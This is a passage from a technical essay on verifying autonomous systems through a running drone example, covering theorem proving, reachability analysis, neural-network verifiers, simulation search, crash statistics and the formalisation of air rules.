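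Written priorities also need people to check them, because a program can enforce them exactly without revealing gaps in them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents a system that enforces SLEEC rules while a robot is working. Experts who reviewed the rules for its care-robot example generally agreed that each was linked to the right ethical principles, but they found some principles missing. One also noted that the example involves two people and that a principle might apply to either or both of them.

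No technique in the first table is strong for all three layers, because each depends on something that at least one layer lacks. The exhaustive techniques need a model, but models of the reactions are approximate, and there is no model of the unforeseen situations in the principles layer. Testing and runtime verification don't need a model, but they still need a specification or a judge. Runtime verification comes closest to serving all three layers, and Fisher and colleagues expect it to be essential for the principles layer of unmanned aircraft. However, a monitor can detect a bad choice only if somebody has defined what counts as one.

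How engineers build a system can change whether a layer supplies what a verification technique needs. Model checking rates better than expected in the principles column because BDI agents supply two things it needs that would otherwise be missing. The program itself serves as the model of the decision-making, and the designers have written down its priorities. Luckcuck favours explicit rules for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems for the same reason. If a neural network chose the drone's landing site, most of the evidence for model checking's high rating in that column would no longer apply.

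### Scoring the system instead

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe another way to choose, which starts from a profile of the whole system. It comes from a workshop held in 2024, where researchers discussed case studies such as a fire-fighting drone, a domestic robot and a robot that inspects nuclear facilities. One group gave each case study a score from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics:

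- the openness of its environment
- risk, meaning the severity of a failure multiplied by its probability
- how much the environment, requirements and software will change
- the complexity of the software
- the complexity of the hardware
- the complexity of perception
- how strictly the sector is regulated
- uncertainty about the environment
- how far humans can supervise and control the system
- how quickly a human would have to take over

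The group also scored how much each system needs checking for six general properties, such as safety, security and compliance with SLEEC requirements. They drew the results as radar plots, with one spoke per characteristic. Every case study scored 4 or 5 for risk and 2 or 3 for change, so those two characteristics barely distinguished the systems. Regulation scores ranged from 1 to 5, and the necessary take-over times also differed widely. Self-driving cars needed a lot of checking for all six properties, while the fire-fighting drone and a factory robot needed less because they work in constrained environments and can take fewer actions.

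To choose a technique, an engineer would draw a similar plot of how well the technique handles each characteristic and compare the two shapes. Farrell and colleagues suggest, for example, that runtime verification suits high-risk systems because it can suppress dangerous manoeuvres. They also suggest bounded model checking, which only explores runs up to a certain length, for complex perception. The second match is doubtful because they write elsewhere that traditional verification techniques usually fail to capture the kinds of uncertainty that arise in perception.

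This method covers factors that the three layers leave out, such as regulation and how often the system will change. A team that expects to update its drone every month may prefer a technique whose results it can easily renew, whichever layer the requirement belongs to. The method also gives people from different industries a common way to describe their systems.

However, the scores are subjective, as Farrell and colleagues acknowledge, and the meaning of a high score isn't always clear. The delivery drone reaches an obstacle two seconds after detecting it, so a human would have to take over almost at once. One assessor might rate the urgency and give a 5, while another might rate the time available and give a 0. The group also treats its scores as separate ratings, not as points on a numerical scale, so a score of 4 is not twice a score of 2, and the area inside a plot has no exact meaning.

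Matching the shapes of the plots can also mislead. A technique that scored 5 on every characteristic would suit any system, but its plot would resemble few of theirs. A better test would be whether the technique scores at least as high as the system on each characteristic that affects the requirement. A profile of the whole system also hides differences between layers. The drone would get one score for uncertainty, although its clearance rule involves a few known types of message and its landing decision may involve a street full of strangers. Engineers could avoid this by scoring each requirement separately.

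The larger obstacle is that the method requires profiles of the techniques on these ten characteristics, and nobody seems to have published any. Farrell and colleagues list "standardised scoring rubrics" among the things researchers should produce in the next ten years.

The nearest substitute comes from VALU3S, an EU-funded project on verifying automated systems. *Multidimensional Framework for Characterizing Verification and Validation of Automated Systems* (Agirre, Yazici and colleagues, 2022) describes how the project classified methods on eight dimensions, including the stage of development, the test environment and the type of requirement. The project's catalogue held 55 methods by then. One dimension divides components into those for sensing, thinking and acting, which slightly resembles the three layers. But "thinking" would include both following a rule and deciding to break it,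 and ethical requirements have no category of their own.

The entries are also categories rather than scores. Agirre and colleagues give the full profile of one method, a form of model-based safety analysis that applies to sensing, thinking and acting, and to software, hardware and models. An engineer could find it by searching for any of these, but would not learn where it works best. *Identified gaps and limitations of the V&V methods listed in D3.1* (Ferrari and Schlick, 2021), written for the same project, comes closer to measuring performance. It sorts the limitations of 53 methods into seven types, such as cost, poor scaling and the skill required, and counts the limitations of each method. These counts would make poor scores, though, since a widely used method may have more listed limitations simply because more people have found its faults. The VALU3S online catalogue is therefore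 more useful for drawing up a shortlist of methods than for choosing one.

### Questions for the drone

Until technique profiles exist, engineers can work from the four needs. They can ask the following questions about one requirement at a time:

1. Would competent assessors agree on whether a given flight met the requirement? If not, separate the part on which they would agree and have people judge the rest.
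2. Is there a faithful model of everything the requirement mentions? If so, consider model checking for discrete states and theorem proving for continuous quantities. If not, rely more on simulation and testing.
3. Can an assessor read the reasons for the decision in the program? If so, check the program itself. If not, assess its behaviour from outside.
4. Would a single violation be intolerable? If so, gather the evidence before the system enters service, because a monitor only detects a violation as it happens.
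5. Which assumptions could fail in service? Monitor those.

The engineers should run static analysis on all the drone's conventional code, whatever the answers are, because it takes little effort and is mostly automatic.

The stopping requirement is precise enough because assessors can measure whether the drone hit an obstacle. The equations of motion provide a model, and because speed and distance are continuous, theorem proving is the natural way to show that the drone stops in time. The reasons behind the decision hardly matter, since the controller only has to brake. A collision could injure someone, so the proof has to be completed before the first delivery. The proof depends on assumed values for braking and response time, which the engineers should check in simulation and physical trials. In service, a monitor can compare the drone's actual braking with the assumed value and reduce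 the drone's speed if the braking falls short.

Model checking suits the clearance rule because the facts are discrete, so the model needs only a small number of states for the messages, the clearance and the drone's position. The model checker can try every order of events, including one in which the clearance expires just after the drone has checked it. If the rule is part of a BDI agent, program model checking can examine the agent's own code. An unauthorised entry could put the drone in the path of a helicopter, so a monitor that only records the violation would not be enough. Runtime enforcement could stop the drone at the boundary, but it must recognise an authorised emergency crossing. The main assumption to monitor is that the position estimate is accurate.

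The landing requirement has to be split at the first question, because assessors can agree on the order of the drone's priorities but may not agree on whether a quiet street is more dangerous than a car park with two people in it. If the drone's priorities are explicit, program model checking can show that it always picks the site it believes is least dangerous to people. The engineers then need separate tests of the network that detects people, using images for which they already know the right answer. A panel of people, including some who live under the flight path, would have to judge whether the drone's estimates of danger are acceptable.

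If a neural network makes the whole landing decision, the third question rules out checking its priorities directly. The engineers can still simulate emergencies, have a panel judge the network's choices, and enforce what limits they can in flight, such as refusing any site where a separate detector finds people. That limit needs an exception, because the drone may have nowhere else to land.

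## Proof, simulation and physical trials for the reactions layer

Before engineers try to prove that the drone meets its stopping requirement, they can check on paper that it can. A drone flying at v metres per second travels vt metres during a response delay of t seconds, then v²/(2b) metres while braking at b metres per second squared. Suppose the engineers have cut the delay to 0.2 seconds and, to be cautious, now assume a braking rate of only 5 m/s². At 15 m/s, the drone travels 3 metres before it starts to brake and 22.5 metres while braking. The total of 25.5 metres is within the 30 metres at which the drone detects obstacles.

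This calculation covers a single stop from a single speed. The drone's software measures the distance five times a second and each time chooses whether to brake. The requirement must hold for every sequence of these choices, and showing that it does takes a proof about the whole hybrid system.

### Proving that the drone always stops

The engineers start by modelling the drone as a loop. In each round, the controller reads the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v, and either keeps the current speed or brakes. The equations of motion then run for up to 0.2 seconds, until the next reading. The controller keeps its speed only if

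d > vt + v²/(2b)

which means that the drone could wait for another round and still have room to stop. Otherwise it brakes.

The loop can run any number of times, so nobody can check the rounds one by one. The engineers instead look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every round preserves. The requirement itself, d > 0, does not work as an invariant, because a drone one metre from a wall at 15 m/s satisfies it and will break it in the next round. A better candidate is d > v²/(2b), which means that the drone always has more than its braking distance left. The proof then has three steps:

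1. The invariant holds at the start. An obstacle may come into range just after a reading, so it may be only 27 metres away at the next one, but this is still more than the braking distance of 22.5 metres.
2. Every round preserves the invariant. If the controller keeps its speed, the drone loses at most vt metres, which the controller's test has already allowed for. If it brakes, the remaining distance and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, so the margin between them stays the same.
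3. The invariant implies the requirement. The braking distance is never negative, so if d is greater than the braking distance, it is also greater than zero.

If the first reading is 27 metres, for example, the drone keeps its speed, because 27 is more than 25.5. At the next reading the obstacle is 24 metres away, so the drone brakes and stops 1.5 metres short. The proof uses variables instead of these numbers, so it covers every speed, delay and braking rate for which the first step holds. A person usually has to find the invariant, and a theorem prover for hybrid systems, such as KeYmaera X, checks the steps.

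If a strong tailwind cuts the braking to 3 m/s², the drone needs 3 + 37.5 = 40.5 metres to stop, even if it brakes at the first opportunity. The controller still calculates with 5 m/s² and waits until the obstacle is 24 metres away, so the drone hits it at √(15² − 2 × 3 × 24) = 9 m/s. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about braking no longer holds.

With the weaker braking, the highest safe speed is the solution of 0.2v + v²/6 = 30, which is about 12.8 m/s. The engineers have to change the braking rate in the controller's test as well as the speed limit, because a controller still set for 5 m/s² would not brake from 12.8 m/s until the obstacle was about 19 metres away, when the drone needs about 27.

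### Computing every position the drone can reach

Finding an invariant is harder when the equations include air resistance, a swinging parcel and four motors that respond at different speeds. Reachability analysis avoids this problem by starting with a set of possible initial states, calculating a set that contains every state the system could reach a moment later, and repeating this up to a chosen time. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period.

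For example, suppose the drone starts to brake at 5 m/s² when it is 26 to 27 metres from an obstacle and flying at 14 to 15 m/s. After one second, it is flying at 9 to 10 m/s and is 13.5 to 15.5 metres from the obstacle. After two seconds, it is flying at 4 to 5 m/s and is 6 to 9 metres away. It stops within another second, 3.5 to 7.4 metres from the obstacle. This calculation covers all of the infinitely many starting states within the initial ranges of distance and speed.

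The computed ranges also contain states that the drone cannot reach. After one second, they include a drone 13.5 metres away at 9 m/s, although a drone that slow would be at least 14.5 metres away. These extra states don't matter as long as the set stays clear of the obstacle. But if the set touches the obstacle, the engineers cannot tell from it whether a real flight would. They can then divide the starting states into smaller sets, use shapes that fit more tightly than ranges, or simulate individual flights to look for a real collision.

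Reachability analysis is mostly automatic, but its result applies only to the chosen starting states and time period. The invariant proof covers any number of rounds without fixing values for the speed and braking rate. Engineers might use the proof for the basic stopping rule and reachability analysis for a more detailed model of the drone.

### A proof about two aircraft

Unlike a proof about avoiding a wall, a proof about avoiding another aircraft has to allow for what its pilot might do. One example is the work on ACAS X, a US Federal Aviation Administration system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) set out to prove that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the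 same time.

ACAS X chooses its advice by looking up scores in a precomputed table. Checking the table directly would mean considering at least half a trillion cases, so Cleaveland and colleagues instead derived a "safe region", a condition on the positions and speeds of the two aircraft under which a given piece of advice prevents a near collision. The safe region serves the same purpose as the stopping-distance test in the drone's controller.

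*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) sets out the theorem for an earlier model, which assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. The aircraft start in the safe region. In each round, the system either gives new advice that satisfies the safe-region condition or leaves the old advice in place, and the aircraft then accelerate and move. The theorem states that the aircraft never collide, however many rounds there are.

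Cleaveland and colleagues dropped this assumption by treating the encounter as a game. One pilot follows the advice and picks an acceleration, and then the other picks a manoeuvre. They proved that the first pilot always has a choice that avoids a near collision. A plan that relies on cooperation can fail even when the other pilot isn't hostile, because a confused pilot might turn the wrong way.

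The theorem holds only if the first pilot accelerates at no less than a quarter of the strength of gravity when the advice requires a change, and the other aircraft's vertical acceleration stays below a fixed limit. No proof would be possible without a limit on the other aircraft, because nobody can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable one. The theorem defines which advice is safe, but proving it does not show that every entry in the table gives safe advice, so the table could still contain mistakes.

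*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that an earlier ACAS X proof required hundreds of hours of human interaction, and presents a way to compute a usable description of the safe region automatically. Because this kind of proof takes so much effort, a drone company is more likely to undertake one if it can reuse it for each new model, which is a good reason to keep the braking rate and delay as variables.

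### When a neural network is the controller

A neural network that flies the drone consists of layers of simple units called neurons, with no stopping-distance test that a person could read. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs. In a common type, the neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A verifier for neural networks tries to show that every input in a given range produces an acceptable output.

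The usual method starts by calculating bounds, much as reachability analysis does. For example, a toy network might have a single input, x, which is a wind reading between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs to produce a steering correction, which must not exceed 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier's first bound on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove the limit. The verifier then considers positive and negative readings separately. In each case one neuron outputs zero, so the correction is at most 1 and the limit holds.

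This splitting is called "branch and bound". Each neuron can be on or off, so a network of 300 neurons could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, but in practice good bounds make most of the splits unnecessary.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition, which compared 13 of these tools. For each task, a tool had to prove a property or give a counterexample within a time limit. The table shows the best result by any one tool on five sets of tasks.

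| Task | Networks | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose turns that avoid other aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 45 networks with 300 neurons each | 186 of 186 solved: 139 proved, 47 violated |
| Keep a quadrotor stable | A controller and a model of the quadrotor's motion | 80 of 80 solved: 68 proved, 12 violated |
| Classify photographs despite altered pixels (VGG16) | One network with 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 proved |
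| Recognise road signs despite altered pixels | Three networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 36 of 45 solved, all violated |
| Classify images that verifiers find difficult | Six networks trained to be verifiable | 38 of 60 solved: 27 proved, 11 violated |

Results on ACAS Xu have improved the most. When researchers first published its properties, some checks took days and others never finished, but three tools have now solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds each. The 63% on the difficult images is better than it looks, since the researcher who proposed the set chose 18 of the 60 tasks because the leading tool had failed to solve them in 1,000 seconds.

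The number of parameters is a poor guide to how difficult a proof is. The VGG16 proofs cover small changes to particular photographs, some to a single pixel, so most of the network behaves almost as it does on the original photograph. They don't establish that the network recognises objects in other photographs. For the drone, such a proof could show that slight camera noise doesn't stop it detecting a particular lamp post, but not that it detects lamp posts in general.

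The quadrotor result is closer to what the drone needs, but its model of the quadrotor's motion is a neural network trained to approximate the real equations. The 68 proofs therefore hold for the approximation, and someone still has to establish how much it differs from the aircraft.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. In another set of image problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while the next-best tool reported 123. ACT may be better at these tasks, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. False proofs would also have been hard to catch in this set, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the tasks, had left out most of those with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce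 proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers use exact arithmetic, while a drone's computer rounds its results. A command just within the limit in the proof may slightly exceed it in flight, so engineers should prove a slightly stricter limit than they need.

### Networks and physics together

A network can satisfy all its individual requirements and still steer the drone into a wall, because each command changes what the sensors measure next. To check the whole loop, a tool bounds the network's commands, uses reachability analysis to find where those commands could take the drone, feeds those positions back into the network, and repeats.

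*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 problems of this kind. One was a quadrotor with 12 state variables, such as its position, velocity and tilt. A network with three layers of 64 neurons adjusts the quadrotor's controls every 0.1 seconds and has to stabilize it at a given altitude within five seconds. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the network does this. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and took almost 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only for a range of starting states 100 times narrower in each dimension, although its simulations suggested that the network worked.

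Another problem, VerticalCAS, is based on ACAS X and uses nine small networks to advise a pilot. The other aircraft starts about 130 feet below, and the pilot is already descending. For an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the controller safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration that the advice permits. If the pilot always chooses the worst one, both tools found a violation. At 25.5 feet per second, they found violations in both cases. As with the drone in a tailwind, the result for the slower descent depends on how strongly the aircraft is assumed to respond.

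The counterexamples also need interpreting. The specification for VerticalCAS requires more than 100 feet of vertical separation during the first ten seconds, when the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally. A violation therefore shows only that the vertical gap fell to 100 feet or less, and engineers would have to continue the run to find out whether the aircraft nearly collided.

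The way a tool models the network's timing also changed a result. Three tools proved that a network swings a pendulum into the required range when it updates its command at fixed intervals. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as responding continuously, and found a violation. Neither result is wrong, but a controller on an ordinary computer updates at intervals, so only the three proofs apply to it.

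The networks in these problems have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, far fewer than the image networks in VNN-COMP have. The set of problems the tools can solve has barely changed since 2025. A spacecraft docking problem remains unsolved despite its simple physics, because its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other craft. Most of the tools also failed on a network that updates every 0.02 seconds to balance a pole, probably because the error in the bounds grows with every update.

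Training can make a neural network easier to verify. On a navigation problem, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the usual way, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of inputs at a time. JuliaReach could verify only the second network. An engineer who wants a neural controller for the drone should therefore choose the verifier before training the network.

None of this extends to the large models that some researchers now want to put in robots. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that formal verification scales badly to such models, and that proofs about a component are useful only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system. They propose keeping the large model out of direct control and having a simpler, verified controller ready to take over.

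### Simulation that looks for failures

Simulation can include gusts, sensor noise and a swinging parcel without requiring an invariant for them, but choosing which flights to simulate is difficult. If one flight in a million ends in a collision, a million randomly chosen flights have a 37% chance of including no collisions. Engineers therefore use search methods that steer the simulator towards failures.

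Such a search needs a score for each run, not just a pass or fail. For the drone, the score could be the distance left to the obstacle when it stops. Suppose the search varies the tailwind, and the drone brakes as soon as it can after detecting an obstacle. When the wind leaves 5 m/s² of braking, the drone stops with 4.5 metres to spare. At 4.5 m/s² it has 2 metres left, and at 4.2 m/s² it has only 0.2. Because the distance shrinks as the wind increases, the search keeps adding wind, and at 4.1 m/s² the drone hits the obstacle. A formula would give the same limit in this simple case. In a detailed simulator, the search can also vary the parcel's weight, the timing of a gust and the angle of the obstacle, and may find a combination that no engineer would have thought of.

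*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) cites work on searches that follow the score using evolutionary methods, which repeatedly modify the most dangerous scenarios found so far, or reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. All such searches can get stuck, so a search that finds no failure is only weak evidence that none exists.

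A search also distorts the failure rate, because it is designed to produce dangerous flights more often than they would occur in service. Engineers can correct for this if they know how much more likely they made each event. If the simulator produces a certain gust in one flight in 100, but the gust occurs in one real flight in a million, each collision it causes should count as 1/10,000 of a collision. The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimate of how often such gusts occur.

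*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assessed Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe scenarios. With a crash rate that high, even a fairly short trial will show that something is wrong, but a much safer system would be harder to assess.

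### From the simulator to the real drone

A simulator may produce failures that would not happen in reality and miss some that would. The field-test study that Luckcuck cites measures only the misses. The researchers started with 33 bugs that they had already found outdoors, and the simulator missed only one. This result does not show how many false alarms the simulator would raise or how accurately it would predict a stopping distance.

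Physical equipment can also have limitations that a simulator leaves out, as Farrell and colleagues report of a robot arm for grasping space debris. In another of their case studies, engineers used both laboratory trials and a simulator to test a drone that inspects mines. The drone has no GPS underground, so if it loses its signal it must retrace its path and land by itself. The simulator let the engineers add obstacles such as people, whom they could hardly have put in the drone's way in a physical trial.

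For the delivery drone, engineers can measure the simulator's error by making the same stop in the simulator and outdoors, with the same speed, parcel and wind. Suppose the simulator predicts 25.5 metres and the real stops take between 26 and 27.5 metres. The engineers could correct the simulator, or treat any simulated stop that leaves less than 2 metres of clearance as a failure. But either adjustment is only reliable in conditions like those of the trials. The simulator is most useful for conditions too dangerous to fly in, where the engineers have no measurements to compare it with.

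The trials should concentrate on the assumptions behind the proof. Fifty stops with the heaviest parcel and the strongest permitted tailwind would test the 5 m/s² assumption better than 500 stops in calm weather. Engineers should also record the braking rate each time, not just whether the drone stopped. If the rate falls from 5.8 to 5.1 m/s² as the battery drains, they can see that it is nearing the assumed 5 m/s² before anything has failed.

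### What failure-free trials can prove

Sometimes the engineers can only count failures. If trials fail independently with the same probability p, the probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the drone makes n stops without a collision, the engineers can be 95% confident that its collision rate is below about 3/n. After 300 such stops, the bound is about 1%.

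With a 1% bound, a fleet that makes 10,000 such stops a day could still have 100 collisions a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the engineers would need three million stops without a collision. A single collision would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble real service and nobody changes the drone during them.

The think tank RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. RAND estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. The human rate has changed little since. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes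 per 100 million miles since 2014.

The distance no longer looks impossible to drive. According to Waymo's safety data, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly RAND's estimate. This does not show that they passed RAND's test, which requires no deaths, because Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries.

### Robotaxi crash data

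The results for serious crashes are still strong. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. Even allowing for chance, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, far below the human rate of 0.21. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction is 82%.

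The serious-crash figure has held up as the mileage has grown. At the end of 2025, after 170.7 million miles, Waymo reported a 92% reduction, and Quartz (2026) reported 94% for the period up to March 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

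These comparisons depend on the human benchmark. Waymo has to report even minor contacts, while many human crashes never reach the police. The company corrects for this underreporting in its figures for all injuries but not for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

In three cities, the cars have had no serious crashes at all, so the 3/n bound applies directly.

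| City | Miles (millions) | Upper bound, serious crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The record is perfect in all three cities, but the evidence is stronger in some than in others. In Los Angeles, the bound is far below the human rate. In Austin, it is only just below, and it would not be below if the company required 97.5% confidence instead of 95%. In Atlanta, the cars have not driven far enough to show that they are safer than human drivers. They probably are, given the results from the other cities, but this assumes that Atlanta's streets pose similar problems.

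The same assumption weakens as a fleet moves away from the conditions in which it built its record. Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and the human benchmark excludes freeways. A rare event that depends on fog, snow or high speed may be missing from hundreds of millions of miles of driving if the cars seldom meet those conditions.

The totals also combine types of crash that fell by different amounts. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The data include every crash regardless of fault, so in some of the rear-end crashes a human driver may have hit a robotaxi from behind. Crash counts also don't show which layer failed. A collision at an intersection could result from late braking in the reactions layer, a misapplied rule about priority, or a poor choice between two dangers.

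### When the software changes

The mileage totals pool driving by different versions of the software. Strictly, the 3/n bound applies only to a system that stays the same, so the count restarts with each new version. At the end of 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a new version would need about 14 million miles, or three and a half weeks, without a serious crash to show that its serious-crash rate was below the human rate. For deaths, it would need 275 million miles without one, which would take well over a year. A company that updates its software every few months could not gather the evidence on deaths for any one version.

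Most updates change only part of the software, so it would be unreasonable to ignore all the miles driven before an update. But someone has to argue that the old record still applies, because the record alone cannot show that. Waymo describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready.

Engineers can reduce the problem by tracking what each piece of evidence depends on. If the drone's developers rewrite the braking software, their measurements of how hard the motors can brake in a tailwind are still valid, because the motors are the same. But they need to replay the stopping proof for the new controller, repeat the simulated search for failures and fly a smaller set of physical stops to confirm the response time. If they fit new propellers instead, the controller's code and the proof are unchanged, but they have to measure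 the braking rate again. If they retrain a neural network that controls flight, they should repeat all the checks on it, because retraining can change its behaviour in any situation.

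## Static analysis and model checking for the rules layer

The clearance rule for the hospital's helicopter pad involves no braking rates or gusts, so engineers may be able to check every case. Somebody first has to translate the written rule into a formula with the same meaning. This step is easy to underestimate, because a model checker will also accept a formula with a different meaning.

### From a written rule to a formula

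Webster and colleagues translated seven requirements from the UK's Rules of the Air for their virtual unmanned aircraft. They ended up with seven formulas, but not one for each requirement. Three requirements about avoiding collisions share a single formula, while a requirement to get permission before moving around an aerodrome needs three, for taxiing, lining up and taking off. The shared formula is

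□(B intruder → ◇B emergencyAvoid)

where B means "the agent believes". Whenever the agent believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it must at that moment or later believe that it has switched to a phase of flight called "emergency avoid".

One of the three requirements obliges the commander to take "all possible measures" to prevent a collision. Webster and colleagues interpreted this vague phrase as switching to emergency avoid, because that is the only thing the agent can do about an intruder. This is reasonable, but it ties the meaning of the law to one version of the software. If engineers later gave the agent a way to warn the other pilot by radio, the old formula would no longer capture the rule.

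Two more rules require the aircraft to stay at least 500 feet from people, vehicles and structures, and at least 1,000 feet above nearby obstacles when it flies over a town. Both allow exceptions with written permission from the UK regulator. The formulas omit these exceptions, which makes them stricter than the law. The formulas also exempt the aircraft from both rules while it is taxiing, taking off or landing. The sentences that Webster and colleagues quote from the law don't include this exemption, but without it the aircraft could never use a runway, because it would have to stay 500 feet from every structure.

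The formula for the weather rule is much stricter than the rule itself. An aircraft that cannot contact its destination by radio must not begin a flight there if forecasts show poor visibility or low cloud on arrival. In simplified form, the formula is

□(badForecast → □waitingAtRamp)

The second □ means that once the agent has seen a bad forecast, it must wait at the ramp forever, even if the weather clears. The law only forbids starting the flight while the forecast is bad:

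□(badForecast → ¬beginFlight)

where ¬ means "not". An agent that waited an hour for better weather and then left would obey the law and fail the check. The law's actual limits, 10 kilometres of visibility and a cloud ceiling of 1,500 feet, appear in neither formula. They belong to the software that tells the agent whether visibility is low. If that software used 1 kilometre by mistake, the agent would still pass.

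Rules can also conflict. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) quotes another rule, that aircraft near an aerodrome must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. If two aircraft meet head-on there, this rule forbids the right turn that the other requires. Fisher and colleagues note that engineers can use formal methods to check whether a system can meet all its requirements at once, even before they build it.

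That check would miss this conflict unless the engineers specify that aircraft meet, because all the formulas are true in a run in which none do. The head-on rule also needs its time limit, or the aircraft could satisfy both rules by waiting until it has left the aerodrome before turning right. If the limit is ten seconds, an aircraft that is still near the aerodrome at the end of that time cannot satisfy both formulas, and the engineers have to decide which rule takes priority.

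An "if…then" formula is also true when the "if" part is never true. An agent with a broken detector never believes that there is an intruder, so it satisfies the collision formula. To catch this, engineers can have the model checker try to prove that the agent never believes there is an intruder. If the detector works, the proof will fail, and the counterexample will show a run in which the rule applies.

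### Letting software draft the formulas

In 2021, Fisher and colleagues wrote that it was not possible to translate written standards into formal specifications automatically, though tools could already do part of the job. Luckcuck describes one called FRET, which translates requirements written in restricted English into temporal logic. An engineer might write "when headOn, the drone shall within 10 seconds satisfy turnRight". The sentence pattern includes a place for timing, which prompts the writer to consider a deadline. But someone still has to fit the law into the pattern, and most of the interpretation happens during that step.

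Language models can draft a formula from the wording of the law, so "not possible" is no longer true of drafting. Accuracy is the harder problem, because a wrong formula looks as exact as a right one. A translator could easily swap the two halves of the clearance rule, for example. Four short examples where anyone can say what the law requires are enough to expose that mistake.

| What the drone does | Lawful? | □(enter → clearance) | □(clearance → enter) |
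|---|---|---|---|
| Enters with clearance | Yes | True | True |
| Stays out without clearance | Yes | True | True |
| Stays out although it has clearance | Yes | True | False |
| Enters without clearance | No | False | True |

The swapped formula gives the wrong answer in the last two rows. It forbids a drone with clearance from staying outside and allows one without clearance to enter.

Engineers can also get two independent translations of a rule and have a tool search for a run on which the translations disagree. A lawyer who cannot read temporal logic can still say whether the drone acted lawfully in that run. Agreement between the translations is weaker evidence, particularly if the same language model wrote both, since it may have misread the rule the same way twice.

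This checking is worthwhile even if the translator is usually right. If it gets each formula right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all the formulas in a set of 50 are right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

### What static analysis can prove

Once the engineers trust the formula, they need to know whether the software obeys it. Static analysis is the cheapest place to start. Suppose the area around the helicopter pad is 240 metres across, and the drone runs this code when it gets there:

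```
left = expiry - now;          /* seconds until expiry, 0 to 120 */
if (requested && left > 0) {
    speed = 240 / left;       /* speed needed to cross in time */
    enter_area(speed);
}
```

The code calculates how fast the drone must fly to cross before its clearance expires. It divides by `left`, so it would fail if `left` were zero.

A tester would try particular values of `left`. Abstract interpretation instead follows the whole range of possible values through the program:

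1. After the first line, `left` is between 0 and 120.
2. The condition lets the program continue only if `left` is above zero, so inside the braces it is between 1 and 120.
3. The speed is therefore between 2 and 240, and the program never divides by zero.

These steps cover every run of the code. If the programmer had written `left >= 0`, the range inside the braces would include zero and the analyser would report a possible error.

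The code still breaks the clearance rule because it checks whether the drone has requested clearance, not whether the controller has granted it. If the drone's request includes a proposed expiry time, `left` will have a sensible value before the controller has replied. An analyser that looks for common errors will find nothing wrong.

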